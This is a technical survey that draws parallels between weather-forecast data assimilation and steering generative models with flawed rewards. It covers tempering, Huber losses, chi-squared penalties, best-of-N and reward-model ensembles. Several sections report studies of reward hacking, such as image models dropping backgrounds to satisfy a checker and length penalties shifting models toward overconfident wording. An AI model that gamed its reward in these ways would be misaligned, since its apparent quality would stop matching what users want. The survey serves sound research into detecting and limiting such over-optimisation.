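Inflation is the right remedy if the base model is too narrow and the reward is trustworthy. In the earlier case, the best output varies from prompt to prompt with variance 1, and the reward's peak misses it by an unbiased random error, also with variance 1. If the base model has a variance of only 0.25, the gain is 0.2. The tilted distribution then has variance 0.2, but its mean has an expected squared error of 0.68. Multiplying the base model's variance by 4 restores the gain to 0.5, and the tilted variance and expected squared error both become 0.5.

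If the base model were correct, the same inflation would make the gain too high. Miyoshi (2004) notes in *A review of the deterministic ensemble Kalman filtering methods and related techniques* that multiplicative inflation and added noise both make a filter suboptimal. Forecasters accept this loss because too little spread can be much more damaging.

A biased reward can mislead a developer who uses the data to decide whether to inflate the base model. Many adaptive schemes compare the innovations with their expected size. If the forecast and the readings are unbiased, the average squared innovation should be P + R. In the running example, P + R is 2, but the innovation is 4, which squares to 16. A forecaster who trusted R = 1 would conclude that P should be 15. The gain would then be 0.94, the mean 3.75 and the expected squared distance from the best output 8.5. Real schemes adjust the inflation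 factor gradually, but a reward that always peaks at 4 would keep pushing it up.

The same gap could equally mean that R should be 15, which would leave the mean at 0.25. Forecasters often have a reason to attribute the excess to the forecast, because they can test an instrument against others and estimate R separately. Without a similar check on the reward, a developer can't conclude from a large gap that the base model is too narrow.

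### Restoring diversity after steering

Inflation after the update can't change the gain of that update. In the running example, restoring the original spread turns N(2, 0.5) into N(2, 1). The outputs become more varied, but their mean is still 2. Their expected squared distance from 1 rises from 1.5 to 2, which is the value without steering.

The extra variety can still be useful if someone whose judgement is more accurate than the reward picks the final output. At λ = 4 the tilted distribution is N(3.2, 0.2), and fewer than 1 in 100,000 outputs fall within 0.25 of the best one. Restoring a variance of 1 raises that share to nearly 2 in 100, so a careful reader could find several good ones among a few hundred outputs. Ranking the outputs by the original reward would remove this advantage.

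The mean stays at 2 only if no further update follows. If a sampler applies the whole reward repeatedly and restores the spread each time, the gain remains at 0.5 and the mean moves to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 over four rounds. Without restoration, the variance shrinks each round, so the mean moves more slowly and reaches only 3.2 after four rounds. Relaxation inside the loop therefore increases the effect of a wrong reward, just as inflating the base model does.

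### Limiting variables that nobody observes

In places with few observations, a small ensemble can overestimate the forecast variance instead of underestimating it, and uniform inflation makes this worse. *Controlling overestimation of error covariance in ensemble Kalman filters with sparse observations* (Gottwald, Mitchell and Reich, 2018) mentions reconstructions of past weather that have large regions without data. It proposes a variance-limiting filter, which uses the long-run mean and variance of an unobserved variable to constrain that variable's estimate.

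The filter treats the long-run mean as an extra reading. For one variable, let A be its long-run variance and P* its variance after the filter has used the real observations. The error variance R_w of the extra reading must bring the final variance down to A. Since precisions add, 1/P* + 1/R_w = 1/A, and therefore

1/R_w = 1/A − 1/P*.

If P* is 4 and A is 1, R_w is 1.33. The extra reading reduces the variance to 1 and moves the estimate three quarters of the way to the long-run mean. Setting R_w = A would reduce the variance to 0.8, which is too low. If P* is below A, the formula gives a negative R_w and the filter leaves out the extra reading.

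Gottwald and colleagues tested this on the 40-variable Lorenz-96 model with a 41-member ensemble. When the filter observed every fourth variable at intervals equivalent to three hours, the limit reduced the root-mean-square error from 2.42 to 1.30. At 24-hour intervals, the error fell only from 2.84 to 2.70. The limit also made little difference when the filter observed at least every second variable. Errors of up to 10 percent in the long-run statistics had little effect on the results.

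The limit also reduced blow-ups. With very precise readings of every fifth variable taken every 21 hours, the ordinary filter blew up in 94 percent of runs and the limited filter in none. Stability again did not ensure accuracy, because the limited filter was less accurate than the observations alone in the conditions where the ordinary filter blew up.

A possible counterpart in steering is to keep the statistics of features that the reward does not score at their values under the base model. This is an inference from the mathematics, since Gottwald and colleagues tested only filters. Their rule would also have to change, because the variance-limiting filter responds only to excess variance. In the running example, steering shifts and narrows the unscored second property, so the filter would have no effect.

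A modified version could always include the extra reading. If the sampler treats the base model's average of 0 as a reading of the second property with error variance 1, the average of that property falls from 1.6 to 0.95. The average of x also falls, from 2 to 1.62, because the two properties are correlated. If users want x = 1 and the second property at 0, both averages move closer to what they want. But if they want the second property at 1.6, the extra reading raises its expected squared distance to that value from 0.68 to 0.82.

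Long-run weather statistics describe the real atmosphere, so an estimate far outside them is probably wrong. But a base model's statistics describe what it usually produces, and users may be steering it because they want something else. Restraining a feature therefore makes sense only when developers have reason to believe the base model already gets it right. They must also be able to measure the feature, so they can't restrain side effects that nobody has thought of.

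## Does weakening or capping the reward help?

Lowering the reward strength everywhere is called tempering. In the running example, halving the strength roughly halves the expected squared distance from the best output. A cap instead leaves ordinary scores or readings almost unchanged and limits how far an extreme one can move the result. Forecasters rely mainly on caps because their worst observations are rare and very wrong.

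### What tempering can and can't do

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power below one, which multiplies every score by the same factor. HedgeTune does this with one fixed strength, while Entropic Particle Filtering and damped guidance do it mostly in the early steps.

As the running example showed, weakening or capping the reward helps only if the output users want lies between the base model's mean and the reward's peak, because changing λ does not move the peak.

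Tempering also protects poorly against gross errors. At λ = 0.39, the earlier reading of 4 mistyped as 40 would still move the mean to 11.25, while a good reading of 1 would move it by only 0.28 instead of 0.5. Holm (2014), in *Variational Quality Control*, traces the problem to the Gaussian assumption, under which an observation's weight doesn't depend on its value.

### How ECMWF treats outlying observations

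The Huber norm makes the weight depend on the value. Let d be the gap between a reading and the state, in units of the expected error. The loss is

d²/2 for |d| ≤ τ, and τ|d| − τ²/2 beyond that.

The Huber loss matches the Gaussian loss up to a threshold τ and is linear beyond it, so a reading's pull on the analysis stops growing once the two differ by more than τ. A reading that differs by 5τ pulls a fifth as hard as it would under the Gaussian loss.

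Before 2009 ECMWF treated outliers much more harshly, rejecting readings more than about 5 standard deviations from the forecast and giving almost no weight to outliers that passed this first check. That makes sense if outliers are gross errors with no relation to the weather. *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2014) tested this assumption on 18 months of gaps between observations and forecasts. Gross errors would give a flat tail, with gaps of 9 standard deviations about as common as gaps of 5. For most instruments the counts instead fell off exponentially between 2 and 9 standard deviations, as the Huber norm assumes. One exception was data from Chinese aircraft, which reported temperatures above freezing with the wrong sign for three months in 2007.

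The old limits did the most harm in storms. ECMWF typically discarded a surface pressure reading if it differed from the forecast by more than about 4 hectopascals, but near the centre of a deep cyclone the forecast can be wrong by more than that. *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010) reports that the Huber norm allowed ECMWF to relax the first limit from about 5 to 15 standard deviations. Forecasts generally improved, and ECMWF still uses the method for conventional observations.

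Fisher warns in *How does 4D-Var handle Nonlinearity and non-Gaussianity?* that non-Gaussian errors can in principle give the 4D-Var cost function several minima. The Huber loss is convex, so it adds no minima when the reading depends linearly on the state.

Relaxing the limits so that the system accepts outliers can let an isolated station with a constant bias do more damage, and such a station is hard to detect. ECMWF therefore blacklists stations that are consistently poor and corrects the biases of others separately. Tavolato and Isaksen also fitted the Huber norm only after discarding systematically wrong observations. A reward that always peaks at 4 is more like a station with a constant bias than a single mistyped digit.

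### Replacing the log-likelihood with another loss

The Huber norm can still be read as a probability distribution for the instrument's errors, a Gaussian with exponential tails. Generalised Bayesian updating drops that requirement. Boustati, Damoulas and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Bayesian Filtering via Sequential Monte Carlo*, write the update as

posterior(x) ∝ prior(x) × exp(−loss(x, reading)).

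A generalised Bayesian update multiplies the prior by exp(−loss) and normalises the result. This is Bayes' rule when the loss is the negative log-likelihood, and it gives the tilted distribution used in steering when the loss is −λ times a reward. Steering is therefore a generalised Bayesian update, so robust losses designed for filters can also be tried as rewards.

Their filter takes its loss from the β-divergence, a measure of mismatch that is less sensitive to outliers than the KL divergence. For an instrument with Gaussian errors, a particle's log-weight becomes g^β/β, where g is the likelihood of the reading given that particle and β lies between 0 and 1. As β approaches 0, the filter becomes an ordinary particle filter. With β = 0.1 and an error variance of 1, the log-weight falls from 9.1 for a perfect fit toward 0 for a very poor one, so two particles' weights can differ by a factor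 of at most about 9,000.

If two particles sit at 0 and 1 and the mistyped reading is 40, an ordinary filter gives the second particle about 10¹⁷ times the weight of the first, so one bad reading can collapse the whole population. With β = 0.1, both particles are treated as fitting equally badly, so their weights stay nearly equal.

Boustati and colleagues tested this on a simulated moving target. In a tenth of the observations, they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 100. Over a wide range of β, the β filter's median error was about a tenth of the ordinary particle filter's and a hundredth of the Kalman filter's. It was close to the error of a filter given the true noise distribution. In a navigation task, the ordinary filter's effective sample size dropped sharply at each outlier, while the β filter kept more of its particles. On air-pollution readings from a London sensor,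 the best setting cut the particle filter's error from 0.116 to 0.059. Its 90 percent intervals contained 80 percent of the values, up from 65 percent, so it was still somewhat overconfident.

Boustati and colleagues choose the β that best predicts past observations, measured by median absolute error to limit the influence of outliers. This works because most past readings were good. With a flawed reward, choosing β by how well it predicts more scores from that same reward would only favour agreement with the reward.

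### A Kalman filter that discounts surprising readings

The ensemble Kalman filter needs a robust loss that keeps the update Gaussian. Reimann and Reich (2026), in *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification*, get one from diffusion score matching, which compares the gradients of log-densities instead of the densities themselves. Let s² be the squared innovation divided by its expected size, P + R. Their filter multiplies the precision of the reading by

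2 / (1 + s²/q²),

where q² is a tuning constant that they set to the number of observations. The factor lies between 0 and 2, so the filter trusts a reading more than usual when it agrees with the forecast and less when it doesn't. The filter also lengthens the innovation slightly.

In the running example, s² is 16/2 = 8, so the factor is 2/9 and the error variance rises from 1 to 4.5. The innovation grows from 4 to 4.44 and the gain is 0.18, which gives a mean of 0.81 and a variance of 0.82. The table compares this update with the others for three readings.

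| Update (most probable value) | Reading 1 | Reading 4 | Reading 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.50 | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| Tempered, λ = 0.39 | 0.28 | 1.13 | 11.25 |
| Huber, τ = 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| β-divergence, β = 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.63 | 0.00 |
| Score matching, q² = 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Reimann and Reich prove that the shift in the mean is bounded for every reading and tends to zero as the reading moves away from the forecast. The Huber update is also bounded, but the pull of a distant reading stays at its maximum, τ. The value of 0.95 for a reading of 1 is high because the default setting works poorly with few observations. With a single reading from a correctly specified instrument, the filter adds on average 1.31 times as much precision as it should. The excess disappears as the number of observations grows.

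Reimann and Reich tested the robust version of the filter on the Lorenz models, with up to a quarter of the observations contaminated by errors up to 27.5 times the normal size. On the 40-variable Lorenz-96 model, the 90 percent intervals of the ordinary localised filter contained the truth 92 percent of the time with clean data. With contaminated data, the ordinary filter lost track of the true state, and its median coverage across contamination levels fell to 12 percent. The robust version's coverage stayed between 90 and 92 percent throughout. On the three-variable Lorenz-63 model, with only one variable observed, the ordinary filter was best with clean data and the robust version came second. Under contamination, the robust version also beat an earlier robust filter that can only reduce the weight of a reading. They suggest that the extra weight it gives good readings helped it track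 the chaotic model.

A chaotic forecast needs a steady supply of information to stay near the truth, so a filter that discards too much of it can diverge. One proof that the filter's variance stays bounded on average requires the innovations to stay bounded on average too, but it doesn't show that they do for nonlinear models.

The robust rule can discount good readings when the forecast is wrong, as in the earlier example of a drifting truth, where every reading was perfect. At the hundredth reading, the innovation is 5.05 and its expected variance is only 1.01, so the rule would cut that reading's precision to 8 percent of its normal value. The rule depends on the size of the disagreement, which is the same whether the forecast or the reading is at fault.

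### Clipping in ensemble guidance

Robust Ensemble Guidance applies this kind of cap to diffusion models. Li and colleagues divide each measurement by the spread of its predicted values across the particles to keep a few measurements from dominating the correction. They then clip the rescaled misfits at a fixed quantile of all the misfits at that step. Neither change requires running the simulator again.

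Clipping removes noise but adds bias, because some large misfits are real. Li and colleagues show that clipping reduces the error of an averaged correction exactly when the variance it removes, divided by the number of samples, exceeds the square of the bias it adds. Clipping therefore helps most in small ensembles with rare, extreme misfits.

On a fluid-flow problem with 1,024 particles, the two changes together cut the reconstruction error by 26 percent, from 0.203 to 0.149. Each change alone gave most of that gain. The improvement was only 2 percent with 512 particles and 13 percent with 2,048. The robust version did better in seven of nine combinations of noise and missing data. For black-hole images, the signal-to-noise ratio rose by 6.2 to 8.2 decibels, making it the highest of any method tested. However, those images fitted the telescope data less closely than images from some competing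 methods. One standard measure of misfit, which should be near 1, was between 4 and 7, compared with 1.3 to 2.2 for the best competing method.

These problems have many measurements, most of them good, but with a single reward there is nothing to compare a misfit with. In the running example, the particles' misfits follow N(4, 1), so a threshold at the 90th percentile would be about 5.3. Clipping would affect only the tenth of particles farthest from the peak at 4, and the rest would move towards it as before.

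### Coverage and the limits of any sampler

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show how much a careful sampler can recover from a flawed reward when it draws answers from a language model and scores them. They measure the reward's flaw by ε², its mean squared error over the base model's outputs, and a method's failure by its regret, which is how far its average true quality falls below that of a better comparison distribution.

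Whether weakening or capping the reward helps depends on coverage. Let w(x) be the probability of output x under the comparison distribution divided by its probability under the base model. The coverage coefficient C is the average of w over the comparison distribution, and a large C means the base model rarely produces the outputs worth having. C is also the reciprocal of the effective fraction of particles, so it is about 17 for the tilted distribution in the running example.

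Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any attainable level of coverage from 16 upwards, some problem forces a regret of at least

¼ √(C ε²).

Suppose the good answers make up 1 percent of the base model's outputs, so C = 100. If the reward is off by 0.5 on all of them and exact on the other 99 percent, its mean squared error is only 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. The formula then gives a regret of 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation doesn't reduce this regret, since the sampler has no other information about which answers are good.

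Best-of-N does worse than this limit. It can multiply an output's probability by up to N, so the average error of the answers it picks can be as large as ε√N. With ε = 0.05, that is 0.5 at N = 100 and 1, the whole range of the reward, at N = 400. If N is small, the sample may not contain a good answer, and the regret from this falls roughly as C/N. Choosing N to balance the two gives a regret of order ε^(2/3), where the limit is of order ε. At ε = 0.001 that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, leaving out the other factors. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems no choice of N does better, and that on some the regret grows as √N. Best-of-N comes close to the limit only under the stricter condition that w is never large for any single output.

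### Chi-squared regularisation

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, changes the penalty for leaving the base model. Instead of the KL divergence it uses the chi-squared divergence, which is half the base model's average of (w − 1)². Call the size of the penalty b. Raising w for one output gains its reward r and costs b(w − 1), and setting the two equal, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, gives

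w(x) = max(0, (r(x) − c)/b).

An output's probability now grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a cut-off c, whereas tilting makes it grow exponentially with the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and b = 0.1, no output can become more than 11 times as likely as before. A KL penalty of the same size allows a factor of up to e¹⁰, about 22,000.

This matters most for rare outputs that the reward badly overrates. In the earlier example, an output that the base model produces once in a trillion draws dominated the tilted distribution when its scaled reward was about 28 higher than the rest. With the chi-squared penalty at b = 1, the same output would become only 29 times as likely, so it would still almost never appear.

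The sampler works in two stages:

1. Draw N answers, score them, and find the cut-off c at which the average of max(0, (r − c)/b) over these answers is 1.
2. Go through a set of answers in turn, accept each with probability w divided by its largest possible value, and return the first one accepted.

Because w is bounded, the number of answers needed is on the order of the reward's range divided by b, up to a logarithmic factor. With a KL penalty, the same procedure can need a number exponential in that ratio. Setting b to ε/√C makes the regret match the lower bound up to a constant, and for any fixed b the guarantee still holds as N grows. But nobody knows ε or C for a real prompt, so developers still have to tune b.

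Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and exam questions in mathematics and chemistry, using four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, first for the chi-squared method and then for best-of-N with 8,192 answers.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
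| OASST, 1.4B | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma, 2B | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The chi-squared method is ahead in 8 of the 12 cases, but the error ranges are clearly separate in only one, the weakest reward model on GSM8K. The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because it used the best b for each case while best-of-N used the same very large N throughout. Huang and colleagues think the tasks make the difference look smaller than it is. When an answer is either right or wrong, the stricter coverage condition holds whenever the ordinary one does, and best-of-N is nearly optimal if N is well chosen. The experiments give stronger support to the claim that the chi-squared method doesn't deteriorate at large N than to the claim that it beats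 a well-tuned best-of-N.

The theory guarantees little when the reward is wrong everywhere. In the running example, the flawed reward differs from a correct one by 3x plus a constant, so ε is 3 even after removing the constant. A regret bound of order √(Cε²) is then about 3.5, even for a comparison distribution as close as the correct tilt, N(0.5, 0.5). Steering could improve true quality, −(x − 1)²/2, by at most 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

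### Evidence that a KL penalty only delays hacking

Training experiments cast doubt on tempering. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train image models on rewards such as GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes. The models learned to draw the requested objects and leave out the background. A KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. Liang and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long the optimisation takes. Adding a second reward, trained on human preferences, delayed the hacking and made it milder, but the shortcuts could still dominate after enough training.

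This observation is based on sample images, with no measure of how much hacking occurred. It also concerns training, which may stop far from the optimum of its objective. But for exact steering, the tilt formula leads to the same conclusion. Changing λ moves the target along a single path of distributions, and tempering only determines how far along that path the sampler goes. Two settings with the same average reward are the same point on the path, so they have the same flaws. The chi-squared penalty and the Huber norm follow different paths, where outputs can be better or worse at the same average reward.

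### When the rare output is the right one

A simple cap can even move the peak. Suppose a developer replaces every score above −4.5 with −4.5. In the running example, all outputs between 1 and 7 then get the same score, so the peak moves to 1, the most likely of them under the base model. But to choose the cap, the developer must already know the point at which a higher score stops meaning a better output.

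For the running example, the next table gives the expected squared distance between each method's output and three outputs that users might want. The settings are arbitrary, so the table isn't a ranking of the methods.

| Method | Mean | Variance | Users want −1 | Users want 1 | Users want 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 17.00 |
| Full reward, λ = 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
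| Tempered, λ = 0.39 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 5.23 | 0.73 | 8.98 |
| Huber reward, τ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.96 | 0.98 | 10.02 |
| Chi-squared penalty, b = 1 | 1.30 | 0.37 | 5.68 | 0.46 | 7.63 |
| Score capped at −4.5 | 1.22 | 0.32 | 5.23 | 0.37 | 8.07 |

Every restraint helps if users want 1. If they want −1, each one reduces the damage, but the outputs are still worse than they would be without steering. If the reward is right and users want 4, each one removes much of the gain.

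Forecasters can accept that last drawback more easily because their forecast is usually good, so a reading far from it is more likely to be wrong than one nearby. Even so, ECMWF found that it had been rejecting correct readings in the storms that mattered most. People often steer a model because they want something it rarely produces, and in that case a large distance from the base model doesn't suggest an error. Under the score-matching rule, the sampler responds less to rarer requests. A reward that peaks at 1.7 moves the mean by 1.08, one that peaks at 4 by 0.81, and one that peaks at 40 by 0.10.

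In the toxicity experiment by Yadala Chanchu and colleagues, particle methods raised the share of toxic text from 0.3 to about 70 percent. A sampler that makes no output more than 11 times as likely could raise that share to at most 3.3 percent. That limit would protect users from an output that the reward overrates, but it would defeat a safety tester looking for toxic text.

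## Can the reward's error be estimated and corrected?

A cap limits the damage from a wrong reward but doesn't reveal the error. Weather centres also estimate the errors in their forecast models and instruments directly, and subtract them. To do this, they need some measurements they can trust, as does a developer who wants to correct a reward.

### Letting the forecast model err

Forecasters can represent a model's errors by running several models or several versions of one model. A multi-model ensemble combines models from different centres. A perturbed-physics ensemble runs one model many times, with changes to its approximations for processes smaller than a grid cell, such as clouds. The spread among the forecasts shows how much they depend on these modelling choices, but it leaves out any error that all the models or versions share.

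Weak-constraint 4D-Var instead estimates the model's error. Ordinary 4D-Var treats the model as perfect and can fit the observations only by changing the starting state. *Improving the handling of model bias in data assimilation* (Laloyaux and Bonavita, 2020) describes how the weak-constraint version also adds a correction at every time step. If the model makes the stratosphere too warm, the correction cools it.

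An error in the starting state or an error in the model can often explain the same misfit, so the method needs a way to tell them apart. The version ECMWF introduced in 2009 took the statistics of model error from forecasts with randomly perturbed physics. Those perturbations varied over about the same distances as errors in the starting state, so the method could not separate the two kinds of error and had little effect. The revised version assumes that model errors extend over thousands of kilometres and last longer than the 12-hour window. In tests it reduced temperature biases in the stratosphere by up to half.

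ECMWF adopted the revised version in June 2020. *Reviewing weak-constraint 4D-Var in the stratosphere* (Laloyaux, Polichtchouk and Dahoui) compared two years of the revised version's corrections with radio occultation, which derives temperature from the bending of satellite navigation signals. The corrections closely matched the gap between these temperatures and uncorrected forecasts. But ECMWF also assimilates radio occultation data, so the comparison is not an independent test.

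A forecasting centre cannot detect some model errors, however long it collects data. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (2026) repeatedly corrects a model with a constant bias by the average adjustment made using observations. This removes all the bias that can be detected from the observations. The remaining bias is equivalent to a constant offset in directions that no instrument observes, and if the model is linear, no method can detect that offset from the observations alone.

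### Estimating an instrument's bias

Satellites measure radiation, and their readings often have large biases. Variational bias correction treats an instrument's bias as one more unknown and estimates it together with the state of the atmosphere. For one variable x, a forecast m and a reading y, it chooses x and the bias b to minimise

(x − m)²/2P + (b − b₀)²/2B + (y − x − b)²/2R,

where b₀ is the previous estimate of the bias and B is the variance of that estimate.

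Suppose b₀ = 0 and B = 9 in the running example, where the forecast is 0, the reading is 4, and P = R = 1. The method divides the gap of 4 in proportion to the assumed variances, so x moves to 0.36 and the estimated bias to 3.27. If the true value is 1, the instrument's bias is 3 and the estimate is close. But because the split depends only on the assumed variances, the estimate would still be 3.27 if the true value were 4 and the instrument had no bias.

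If the forecast is biased too, more readings from the same instrument don't separate its bias from the forecast's. Fowler, Francis and colleagues (2025) explain in *The importance of the timing of anchor observations* that the correction can then absorb the model's bias, so the corrected readings can't pull the analysis towards the truth. Forecasters therefore rely on anchor observations, which have negligible bias and go into the analysis uncorrected. The most important come from weather balloons and radio occultation.

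### Two instruments and a biased model

Eyre (2017), in *The effect of NWP model bias on radiance bias correction schemes*, shows the effect in a system with one variable and two instruments. Suppose the model drifts towards a climate that is too warm by M degrees. A balloon provides unbiased readings, and a satellite has a bias that the system tries to remove. Let e be the average error of the analysis. Each cycle has three parts:

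1. The forecast moves a fraction α of the way towards the model's own climate, so its error is f = (1 − α)e + αM.
2. The analysis gives weight w₁ to the balloon, w₂ to the satellite and the rest to the forecast, so e = (1 − w₁ − w₂)f + w₂s, where s is the error left in the corrected satellite reading.
3. The bias correction makes the satellite agree with the analysis on average, so s = e.

With γ = α/(1 − α), the error settles at

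e = M × γ(1 − w₁ − w₂) / (γ(1 − w₂) + w₁).

Eyre chose w₁ = w₂ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 to imitate the Met Office's global system. With these values, the analysis retains 21 percent of the model's bias. With no balloon (w₁ = 0), it retains all of the bias, regardless of the satellite's weight.

The table assumes that M = 2 and that the satellite reads 1 degree too warm.

| Balloon weight | Satellite weight | Analysis error, satellite uncorrected | Analysis error, satellite corrected | Estimated satellite bias |
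|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.01 | 1.04 | −0.04 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.12 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Without balloon readings, the system estimates that a satellite reads 1 degree too cold when it reads 1 degree too warm. Using this estimate to correct the satellite's readings nearly doubles the error of the analysis. With a reasonable share of balloon readings, the same procedure reduces the error by more than a third.

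The value of an anchor is easy to miss because much of it comes from improving the correction of other instruments. When Fowler and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz-96 model, halving the number of anchors always harmed the forecast more than halving the number of corrected observations, although a standard measure of each observation's contribution sometimes ranked the corrected observations higher. Using the same test model, Francis, Fowler and colleagues (2023) found in *The role of anchor observations in disentangling observation and model bias corrections* that a centre without anchors may do better to correct both the model and the instruments than to correct only one.

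### Ensembles of reward models

The closest equivalent of a multi-model ensemble in steering is a set of reward models that score the same output. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

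All three rules beat a single reward model in best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers. The gain in gold score reached about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. With noisy labels, the average still led to over-optimisation, while the other two rules prevented it. This was a favourable test, because random flips do not push every model in the same direction. The labels also came from the gold model rather than from people, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

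Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but given 16 answers to choose from, two with different pretraining seeds ranked a different answer first more than half the time. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed worked better than those that varied only the later training, and both beat single models.

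Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was factual accuracy and too long when it was overall quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The members for each task had all learned from the same data and made similar errors, which combining their scores could not remove.

Shared errors also make an ensemble look more reliable than it is. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) separates the error of the average score from the disagreement between members. If five reward models have errors of variance 1, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average score has an error variance of 0.92, but the members' scores have a sample variance of only about 0.1. A developer who assumed independent errors would divide 0.1 by five and estimate the average's error variance as 0.02, which is 46 times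 too low.

They also prove that the members' scores can't reveal a shared error. If we add any function to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error, all the scores stay the same. In the running example, five reward models all peak at 4. Their scores are consistent with users wanting 4, but equally consistent with users wanting 1 and all five models sharing an error. An offset in an unobserved part of the atmosphere is undetectable for the same reason.

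In one of their tests, four real evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, a panel of five evaluators chose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems and picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators did. No weighting scheme clearly beat the plain average. The answers came from a small model that solved only 3 percent of the problems, so these figures may not apply to stronger models.

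### Penalising uncertain scores

A forecaster who is unsure of an instrument's bias adds the variance of that bias to R, which lowers the gain. Accounting for uncertainty in a reward the same way can have the opposite effect. Suppose an output's reward is uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ². Averaging exp(λ × reward) over the Gaussian uncertainty gives an effective reward of μ + λσ²/2, so among outputs with the same mean reward, the sampler favours those with the most uncertain rewards. The effects differ because a likelihood must sum to one over all possible readings, so uncertainty spreads it out, whereas a reward has no such constraint.

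Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both this formula and a pessimistic alternative. The alternative lets an adversary make the reward worse but charges it for departing from the estimated distribution. For Gaussian uncertainty, the effective reward becomes

μ − λσ²/2.

This is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The general formula approaches the ensemble's average as λ goes to zero and its minimum as λ grows. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an output 2 and the other two score it −1. The average is 1.4, the minimum is −1, and the general formula gives 0.43 at λ = 1.

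In the running example, much depends on the uncertainty estimate. Suppose several reward models assign the same reward to the base model's average output but peak at slightly different points around 4. The table uses λ = 1.

| Treatment of the uncertainty | Mean | Variance | Expected squared distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Average over it, peaks spread by 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
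| Penalise it, peaks spread by 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Penalise it, peaks spread by 0.3 | 1.91 | 0.48 | 1.31 |

The real error in the peak is 3, but if the models' shared training data keeps their peaks within about 0.3 of one another, the penalty has almost no effect.

A developer can also estimate uncertainty from novelty, since a reward model is more likely to be wrong about outputs unlike those it was trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network's prediction error is large for unusual answers, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward. The result is a lower confidence bound, a deliberately low estimate of quality. Unlike the chi-squared penalty, which caps how probable any output can become, a confidence bound penalises each output separately.

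With 512 answers per problem on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. But choosing the least novel answer and ignoring the reward model gave 80.3 percent, so most of the improvement came from preferring typical answers. On two other benchmarks, ignoring the reward did better than combining the two scores, with 11.9 against 10.1 percent on MATH-500 and 22.1 against 11.0 percent on BigBench-Hard. The experiment gives little evidence that the penalty identifies which scores are wrong, and the penalty would work against a user who wants something unusual.

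### Removing one bias can strengthen another

If developers know what a reward gets wrong, they can subtract that error. For example, reward models often favour long answers, so a developer might add a penalty for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a correction can redirect optimisation towards another flaw in the reward.

Suppose, for example, that a reward wrongly favours both length and confident wording. In the base model, each has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.5, because confident answers tend to be shorter. If the reward is the sum of the two, steering at λ = 1 raises the average of each by 0.5. Removing length from the reward lowers average length to 0.5 below the base model's, but doubles the rise in confidence to 1, because the preference for length no longer offsets part of it.

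Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model using reinforcement learning. With the strongest length penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the base model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from brevity, since a shorter answer gives the model fewer tokens to work out a fact.

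They also tested published corrections with best-of-N. One correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a pooled set of answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones. For one reward model, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 percentage points.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test outputs can rule out substitution, because the result also depends on the base model that the developer steers. They surveyed 30 published works on reward corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

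### Risk-averse steering

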